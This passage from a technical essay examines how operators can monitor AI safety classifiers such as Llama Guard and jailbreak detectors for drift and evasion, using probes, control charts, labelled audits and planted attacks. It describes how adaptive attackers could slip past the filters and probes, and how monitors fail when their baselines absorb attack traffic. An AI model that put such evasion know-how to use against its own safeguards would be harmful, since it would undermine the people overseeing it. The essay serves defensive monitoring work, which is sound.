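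The probes were much better than the score at identifying individual misses. On this dataset, a probe that used Llama Guard's internal state found 34.6% of the harmful items that Llama Guard had passed, while one that used only the score found 9.9%, because many missed items had confidently safe scores. The score monitor did about as well in the drift test, probably because the campaigns also contained harmful items that Llama Guard flagged, which changed the overall distribution of scores. It could do much worse against a campaign made up only of harmful items with confidently safe scores.

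Separate probes also show which kind of error has grown, which a single flag rate can't do. In all 100 campaigns, the first alarm came from the passed items. Sandoval and Topcu then built two campaigns of harmless items that Llama Guard wrongly blocks, and both set off an alarm among the blocked items in all ten runs, at a median attack rate of 5.7%.

A third monitor, based on Garg and colleagues' confidence-based estimate of accuracy, alarmed on all 90 clean streams at the same allowance. The share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in the later clean traffic, and a sum that accumulates such a difference over thousands of items will eventually cross even a loose threshold. With an allowance of 5% and thresholds set the same way, the monitor alarmed on only eight streams. Something similar may explain the run in which Leong's CUSUM alarmed constantly.

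After an alarm, reviewers label a sample of traffic, and Sandoval and Topcu retrain the probes. The probes can also correct the classifier by reversing any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. This restored performance to within a set tolerance of its earlier level in 79 of a separate set of 100 cases, usually with 600 labels, half of them used to check the repair. In the other 21, the label budget ran out, and the planned next step was to retrain the classifier itself. But when Sandoval and Topcu drew new samples without the budget limit, retraining the probes was enough in 11 of those 21. They retrained the classifier in only one case, and that case did not establish that retraining it was necessary.

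### One campaign after another

A real filter faces more than one campaign, so Sandoval and Topcu also ran five chains in which a new campaign followed each successful repair. After every repair, they added the latest campaign to the monitor's reference traffic, at the rate it had reached when the alarm sounded. The baseline therefore adapted in steps, after each review.

The five chains completed four, three, three, two and zero repairs. Three ended because no repair met the standard within the label budget. The remaining two ended when a new campaign ran its full course, up to 30% of the traffic, without setting off an alarm. One was a fraud campaign that arrived after four others, and the other was a material-harm campaign that arrived after three. Both categories had set off an alarm in all ten runs when they arrived alone.

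By then, attack material made up 54% of the reference traffic in one chain and 43% in the other. A new campaign mostly replaced earlier attacks and ordinary traffic that already contained many doubtful verdicts, so the number of doubtful verdicts didn't rise. The retrained probes may have become good enough to handle the new campaigns. But reviewers label traffic only after an alarm, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they can't confirm these campaigns were harmless.

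Five chains are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that reviewing each update doesn't fully protect a baseline. Labelled evidence justified every repair, and the monitor still ended up with a reference in which heavy attack was normal. An operator could keep the original clean reference and chart new traffic against both it and the updated one.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

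The campaigns in those tests came from fixed datasets, but people change their attacks over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks were popular each day, sampled ten a day, and paired each with a harmful request. The benign prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

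A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This is direct evidence of lost detection, which most of the other tests lack. A flag chart would struggle to detect such a loss. In the running example, the same 5.3-percentage-point fall in the detection rate would add 106 misses a day and remove 106 flags from the daily 6,790. That drop is smaller than the usual CUSUM's allowance of 170, so the chart's lower sum would tend to stay near zero.

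Piet and colleagues' main remedy was to retrain the detector every week on its own labels for that week's prompts, treating those labels as correct. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, matching the result of retraining on human labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector still recognised most of the new ones. When an attack is entirely new, the detector labels it benign and is then retrained on that wrong label.

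Weekly retraining also complicates a control chart, because a daily chart would get only seven points before it needed a new baseline. An operator could instead keep an old version running in the background, without acting on its outputs, and chart its flags.

To catch unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues propose checking what an attack achieves. When a moderation service rates a model's reply as harmful, their software separates the reusable part of the prompt from the particular request and tries the reusable part with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the software reports a jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed. Attackers can't avoid this check just by rewording their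 prompts if the model's reply is still recognisably harmful.

Charting each category of harm separately may catch changes that a monitor of overall drift misses. *DriftGuard* (2026) examined how toxic comments in Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, changed over time. Its measures of attacks on people's identity moved, but its monitor of overall drift did not alarm. The identity measures relied on annotations in the dataset, which a live service would have to get from reviewers or another classifier. When the moderation model needed updating, training it on a selected mix of new examples worked better than using a balanced random sample.

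### What simulated campaigns leave out

These tests measured quite different things:

| Test | What changed | Was lost detection measured? | Were the attacks designed to fool this classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong, 800 runs | Every prompt after the change | No | One set of five, against DeBERTa |
| Leong, low-rate simulation | 4% to 30% of the stream | No | No |
| Leong, prompts that fooled DeBERTa | 22 added prompts | Yes, by selecting misses | Yes |
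| Sandoval and Topcu, ten campaigns | A new category of harm, rising to 30% | Yes, 10.5% to 40.9% got past | No |
| Piet and colleagues | The popularity of jailbreaks over ten months | Yes, misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% | No, they targeted chatbots |

A campaign from a dataset is a reasonable stand-in for newcomers who bring a subject that the classifier handles badly, but a poor one for attackers who adapt, because its items stay the same whatever the classifier does with them. Suppose 40% of a campaign gets past the filter. The filter flags or nearly flags many of the other items, which helps set off the alarm. Attackers who adapt stop sending those items and produce more like the 40% that passed. The campaign then does more harm per item and leaves less for a monitor to detect, as in the 38 runs that Leong's score monitor missed.

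The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' study evolved under pressure from the chatbots' own safety training. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Their 5.5% figure is therefore closer to the damage from ordinary ageing than to the damage a determined attacker could do if they knew about the detector.

Sandoval and Topcu likewise say that their method doesn't assume an adversary. Their probes might still detect an attack that makes the classifier give the wrong verdict, much as a hidden classifier would, provided the attackers can't learn how the probes respond. But if the operator also lets the probes reverse verdicts, as they propose, anyone who tests the filter can learn about the probes' outputs from the final verdicts. Attackers who keep only the items that pass would then be selecting for items that get past both the classifier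 and the probes. An operator who wants the probes mainly as an alarm may do better not to let them change verdicts.

The attack rates also differ greatly. In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, even the category that the monitor detected earliest made up a median of 6.3% of the traffic by the time the monitor alarmed, while all the attacks in the running example together make up 0.2%. Longer streams let a chart detect smaller changes, but they also give harmless traffic more time to drift, and Leong's mixed-traffic results suggest that drift could quickly become the larger problem.

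None of these studies charted the flag rate, and none let known attackers switch to a method that gets past the classifier. The jailbreak dataset comes closest, because it includes about 13 attacks a day and newer ones gradually displace older ones, but the detector's decline would have lowered the daily flag count by less than one. A direct test would start with attacks that a safety classifier already catches and let attackers use its verdicts to revise them until most get through. The revised attacks would then replace the originals at a realistic rate in varied traffic, while a control chart tracked the flags. Sethi and Kantardzic ran a similar test on phishing pages and mouse movements, but half of their stream was malicious.

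## How much labelled checking does it take to see the misses?

When half of the caught attacks start to evade the filter and attack volume doubles, the flag count falls by only ten, but misses rise from 200 a day to 2,200. An operator can detect this by having staff label a random sample of passed traffic. If they label 1,000 items a day, they would find an average of 0.2 missed attacks a day before the change (one every five days) and 2.2 a day afterwards.

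A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever reviewers find three or more misses in a day. The daily count of such rare finds closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day is about 1 in 870. After the change, the chance of an alarm is 38% a day, and the average delay is under three days. The table applies the same rule to other changes.

| | Misses a day | Average finds in 1,000 items | Average time to an alarm |
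|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 200 | 0.2 | 870 days (false alarm) |
| Detection rate falls to 81% | 380 | 0.38 | 145 days |
| Half of the caught attacks now evade | 1,100 | 1.1 | 10 days |
| 1,000 well-disguised attacks a day join the old ones | 1,195 | 1.2 | 8 days |
| Half evade and attack volume doubles | 2,200 | 2.2 | under 3 days |

The audit detects the well-disguised newcomers, which leave the flag count at exactly 6,790. It is slower than the flag chart at detecting a small loss, such as the fall to 81%, which a CUSUM of flags detects in about 38 days. It is also slow when the evasion affects only one of 20 categories of traffic. The audit would take about 300 days to detect the extra 90 misses a day, while a flag chart of that category would take about three.

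If each item takes 30 seconds to read, 1,000 items take one person a little over eight hours. That is little work for detecting a tenfold rise in misses, but measuring the new level takes far more. Finding three misses in 1,000 items is consistent with anything from about 600 to 8,700 misses a day. To estimate a level of 2,200 misses a day with a standard error of 10%, reviewers would need to find about 100 misses, which means reading about 45,000 items.

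Rarer attacks require proportionally more labels. A service with 200 attacks a day instead of 2,000 would need 10,000 labels a day for the same rule to work equally well.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Almost all the items in such an audit are benign, so even a tiny reviewer error rate matters. If reviewers mislabel 0.1% of benign items as attacks, they add about one false find a day. This raises the average on an ordinary day from 0.2 finds to 1.2, and the three-find rule then raises a false alarm about every eight days.

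Raising the limit to six finds makes false alarms rare again, at about one every 670 days, but lengthens the detection delay from under three days to between nine and ten. A CUSUM that subtracts two from each day's finds and alarms at six works better, giving a false alarm about every 1,200 days and detecting the change in five or six days.

The errors also inflate the estimate of misses. Each find in a sample of 1,000 stands for about 993 passed items, so one false find a day adds nearly 1,000 nonexistent misses to the 200 real ones. Without a correction, an operator would calculate a detection rate of 60% when the true rate is 90%.

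A second reviewer can check every find with almost no extra work, because there is only about one a day. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, hardly any false finds would remain, and the three-find rule would work again. But they probably misjudge the same borderline items, so some false finds would remain.

Reviewers also overlook real attacks, and rechecking their finds doesn't recover them. If reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks the filter missed, they average about 1.8 finds a day after the change, and the three-find rule takes about four days to signal. Attacks that look harmless to both the filter and the reviewers are never counted.

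Changes in how reviewers label items cause more trouble than a steady error rate. If new guidelines raised the share of benign items that reviewers call attacks from 0.1% to 0.3%, the daily average would rise from 1.2 finds to 3.2, the same rise as in the evasion. The operator can guard against this by mixing in items whose labels are already settled and charting how reviewers label them.

### Sampling more heavily at high scores

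Most passed items have very low scores and are almost certainly benign, so an operator may want to spend the labels on items that the filter nearly flagged. Suppose 10,000 passed items a day score just below the threshold, and this band normally contains half of the 200 misses. The operator labels 500 items from the band and 500 from the rest of the passed traffic.

On an ordinary day, reviewers find about five attacks in the band. If half of the 2,200 misses after the evasion fall in the band, reviewers find about 50. The change is obvious on the first day, even if reviewers make some errors.

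To estimate total misses, the operator must correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each find by the number of items it represents. On an ordinary day, a find in the band counts for 20 items and a find elsewhere for about 1,966. The 5 finds in the band represent 5 × 20 = 100 misses, and the average of 0.05 finds elsewhere represents 0.05 × 1,966, or about 100 more.

This design estimates the 2,200 misses no more precisely than a plain random sample of the same size. The standard error is about 1,480 misses either way, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring items, which now get only half the labels. The best split for estimating the total is about 90 labels in the band and 910 elsewhere, which lowers the standard error to about 1,140. Splitting the labels helps more when misses cluster near the threshold. If 90% of them fell in the band, an even split would have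 a standard error of about 690, and a plain random sample would need about 4,600 labels to match it.

Weighted sampling works badly for attacks that the filter confidently scores as benign. If all 2,000 extra misses had low scores, reviewers would still find five misses a day in the band. With 500 labels outside the band, they would also find about one of the low-scoring misses a day, enough for an alarm within a few days. With 50 labels there, they would find one about every nine days, and with none they would never find any. Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attackers would produce low-scoring misses because they discard attacks that pass only narrowly. A substantial part of the sample therefore has to be drawn at random from all passed traffic.

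An operator can also use a second model to choose which passed items to review. A model with the error rates that Leong measured for GPT-4o mini would flag about 7,100 passed items on an ordinary day and 8,800 after the evasion. In a sample of 1,000 flagged items, reviewers would find about 23 attacks before the evasion and 210 after it. Anthropic's review of its unfiltered contractor traffic worked similarly. Finding attacks that also fool the second model still requires the random sample.

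Meta instead weights its samples by views, so a post with 1,000 views is 1,000 times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. This works well for estimating how much harmful material people encounter, but a new evasion that few people have seen yet will rarely appear in the sample.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses an EWMA chart of the average of the largest errors to detect drift in one part of the traffic, because such drift produces a cluster of large errors. The chart signals only increases, since smaller errors aren't a sign of harm.

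### Charts of labelled errors

Machine-learning researchers have developed many charts for tracking a classifier's decisions once each is labelled right or wrong. For a filter, it matters which errors are charted. In a random sample of 1,000 items from all traffic, most errors are false positives, and the evasion raises the average number of errors only from 5.2 to 7.2. Among passed items alone, the average rises from 0.2 to 2.2.

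The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, is the most widely used detector of this kind, according to *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020). It tracks the classifier's error rate over the whole record, which should fall or stay level while the data remain the same. In the version Xu and Klabjan use, the detector adds the standard deviation to the average error and stores the lowest total so far. It gives a warning when the current total exceeds the average error at that low point by two of that point's standard deviations, and it reports drift at three. The system then retrains the model on the data that arrived since the warning.

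Such a detector averages over the whole record, so it becomes slower as the record grows. If an audit of 1,000 items a day had run for a year before the evasion, and finds came at exactly their average rate, the three-deviation rule would signal drift on the ninth day. If the audit had run for three years, it would take 15 days.

An EWMA avoids this by giving older data less weight. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) compares an EWMA of the errors with a baseline, the plain average of the whole record. The chart alarms when the EWMA exceeds the baseline by L standard deviations. The method recalculates L whenever the estimated error rate changes, to keep the rate of false alarms constant. In one artificial test, the correct labels reversed halfway through the stream. The method signalled when to start learning afresh,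 which raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 52% to 90%.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still repeats the earlier choice of λ = 0.2, but that is too large for rare misses if the chart updates after every labelled item. A single miss then raises the EWMA by 0.2, which is 42 standard deviations at a miss rate of 0.02%. Every miss would set off an alarm, about once every five days on ordinary traffic. The operator would have to use a far smaller λ or chart daily totals.

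The published limits don't help either, because Ross and colleagues fitted them only for error rates of 1% and above, and the usual miss rate here is a fiftieth of 1%. One of their formulas also appears to contain a mistake. Rarer false alarms need wider limits, but at an error rate of 10%, the formula for one false alarm per 1,000 items gives a limit of 1.9 standard deviations, while the formula for one per 400 gives 3.4. An operator should therefore calculate new limits by simulation.

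### Comparing each label with its score

A miss is more surprising when the filter gave the item a very low score, and a plain count of misses doesn't reflect this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores in a CUSUM of calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 1% of the items it rates as 1% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks.

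The chart compares two hypotheses about each labelled item. Under one, the stated probability p is correct. Under the other, the true probability is

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The operator chooses δ and γ to describe the loss of calibration that matters. With γ = 1 and δ = 10, the odds of an attack are ten times what the filter's score implies. An attack adds ln(g/p) to the sum, and a benign item adds ln((1 − g)/(1 − p)), which is negative. At these settings, a missed attack scored 0.001 adds 2.3, while one scored 0.3 adds 1.0. A benign item scored 0.001 subtracts about 0.009.

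The chart compares each label with that item's score, so the operator can sample items at some scores more heavily than others without biasing the chart. The scores must be well calibrated at the start, though, and checking that a stated probability of 0.02% is correct takes very many labels.

Fixed limits would give an uneven rate of false alarms because the mix of scores changes over time. Franck and colleagues simulate thousands of possible outcomes at each step, assuming the stated probabilities are correct, and set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step. With that chance at 0.5%, an alarm should come after 200 steps on average if the forecasts stay calibrated. In their simulations, it took 205 to 234 steps with calibrated forecasts and 14 to 43 steps after the forecasts lost calibration.

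They also trained an image classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm over 8,000 images of familiar kinds, then raised one after 47 images of planes and birds. However, every image after the change was of a new kind, and the chart received the correct label for each one.

### Guarantees at every moment

Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm instead of controlling the average time until one. Their test compares an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment with a lower confidence bound on the error rate after it. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the operator sets, so it ignores changes that do little harm. The test allows labels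 to arrive late or in batches.

For traffic that keeps changing, the test concerns the average error rate since monitoring began, which can make it very slow to detect evasion. Suppose the operator tolerates up to 500 misses a day, and evasion begins after a quiet year. The filter then misses 2,200 attacks a day, but the average since the start stays below 500 for the first 64 days, so the test is not supposed to raise an alarm during that time.

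A monitor can detect changes that begin late by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this procedure no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If each test has at most a probability δ of a false alarm, the procedure runs for at least 1/δ steps on average before raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another way to detect late changes, and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

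*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar guarantees with a betting test like the one Leong tried, but applies it to labelled errors. For each item, the method calculates how extreme the classifier's error is compared with its errors on earlier labelled data. If nothing has changed, the bets should break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%.

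The method also adapts to mild changes in the inputs. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, the method gives earlier young patients more weight in the comparison. A second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, triggers this adaptation. It also helps diagnose alarms, because if the inputs look normal during an alarm, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

On three datasets with a harmful change, the method needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled items to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. When both were set up to detect a change at an unknown date, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets. An early version of the theory omitted a necessary assumption. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say the experiments are unaffected.

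Their bets would be nearly useless for a filter with rare misses. A bet returns at most 1.5 times the stake on any one item, however extreme the error, and the evasion adds only two extreme errors per 1,000 passed items. By a rough calculation, even the best constant bet of this form would need about 770,000 labels to grow the stake a hundredfold, while the three-find rule needs fewer than 3,000. A bet designed for rare, large errors could need far fewer labels.

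The adapted method may also fail to signal a rise in misses when attackers send more of a kind of item that the filter already handles badly, because the extra errors can fall within the number it predicts. An operator who uses it should still chart the raw number of misses.

### Labels that come late or never

All these charts depend on labels, so if labels take a week, the alarm comes a week later. In the example, the filter misses 14,000 more attacks than usual in that time. When labels arrive gradually, as payment disputes do, recent days also look better than they were because some disputes have not arrived yet. If only half of the disputes arrive within 30 days, the operator should compare each day's payments with earlier payments when they were the same age.

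Xu and Klabjan try to shorten the wait by combining the delayed error rate with five other signals, four of which need no labels, in a vote. That may work for ordinary drift, which often changes the inputs too. But the label-free signals would mostly not react to a few well-disguised attacks, and in a simple majority vote they could outvote the one signal that measures misses.

Some outcomes never appear because the filter acted. A blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, so the bank doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent. Similarly, when a model warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors treat the patient, which may prevent the predicted outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that monitoring the overall error rate among untreated patients can cause false alarms or long delays,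 because the untreated are mostly those with low predicted risk.

They also show that an analyst can use untreated patients alone to check whether outcomes still match the predicted risk at each level. This works if the choice of treatment depends only on the prediction and earlier data, or if the bias from that choice stays constant.

A filter's blocking mainly hides the outcomes of false positives, while missed attacks remain in the passed traffic. But changing the threshold can make the total count of misses misleading. Suppose the operator responds to the evasion by also blocking the band of items just below the threshold, which holds half of the 2,200 misses. Misses fall to 1,100, although the attackers' method works as well as before on everything that still passes. Charting the share of attacks at each score separately would show that nothing else had improved. Blocking hides less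 when the target is spam or dangerous requests, because reviewers can judge a blocked item from its content.

How much the choice of measure matters is clear from a simulation by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. They took a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days and compared six monitoring procedures, combining three criteria with two sources of data. The criteria were:

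- the average accuracy of the model's positive and negative predictions
- the same accuracy within chosen groups of patients
- whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group

The data came either from ordinary practice or from a setting that partly randomised treatment. All the procedures were CUSUM variants, with the chance of a false alarm held to 10% over 4,000 patients.

Checking for predictions that were too extreme was consistently the most powerful of the three criteria, though its result is harder to interpret. Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected the treatment that doctors seldom chose, and slowed it when the change affected the usual one. A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest of all and sometimes among the slowest.

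The simulation used a tolerance of a two-point fall in prediction accuracy, which would be far too loose for a filter. On a usual day 99.98% of passed items are benign, and after the evasion 99.78% still are. Even if the filter missed all 4,000 attacks, the figure would fall only to 99.6%.

### Planted attacks and user reports

An operator can also send known attacks through the filter and count how many it catches. With 100 planted attacks a day, the filter should catch about 90, with a standard deviation of three, so a serious fault shows up at once. This test would have exposed Starling's failure. When the bank's system was checking only 39 of the 3,088 names on the list, the chance that two names drawn at random would both raise an alert was about one in 6,400.

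Planted attacks test only the methods the operator already knows. After the evasion, the filter still catches 90% of attacks with the old wording, so the test result stays the same while misses rise elevenfold. Adding each new method the audit uncovers keeps the test useful, but it always lags behind the attackers. The test is most helpful for finding out why flags have fallen. If the filter also misses the planted attacks, the fault is probably in the filter or its settings.

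User reports can reveal new methods and take little effort to collect. If users report 5% of missed attacks, the evasion raises the number of genuine reports from 10 a day to 110, an increase that no audit of 1,000 items can match. But the operator doesn't know what share users report, and it can change with the attack. If the new attacks are subtle enough to cut that share to 0.5%, users send 11 reports a day and the chart stays flat.

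### Reading the flag chart and the audit together

The flag chart responds faster than the audit chart, which can mislead an operator who compares them too soon. When half of the attacks that the filter used to catch begin to evade it and volume stays the same, the flag chart usually alarms within a few days, but there is nearly an even chance that the audit chart has not alarmed after a week. If it hasn't, the evidence looks the same as if half of the attackers had left.

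A fall in flags is therefore a reason to label more passed traffic immediately. In 5,000 items, reviewers would find about 5.5 missed attacks on average if the attackers had evaded the filter and 0.5 if they had left. The table applies only if the operator has labelled enough items to tell which happened.

| Flag count | Misses in the audit | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Attacks that the filter used to catch now get through, or the filter has a fault | Planted attacks: if the filter still catches them, the attackers have probably changed their methods |
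| Down | Flat or down | Attackers have left, or benign traffic causes fewer false positives | A sample of flagged items: confirmed attacks fall only if attackers have left |
| Flat | Up | Evasion together with more attacks or more false positives, or a new campaign that the filter hardly detects | The missed attacks themselves: do they share a method, and is it new? |
| Flat | Flat | No change large enough to detect, or attacks that reviewers also take for benign | User reports and later outcomes, such as payment disputes |
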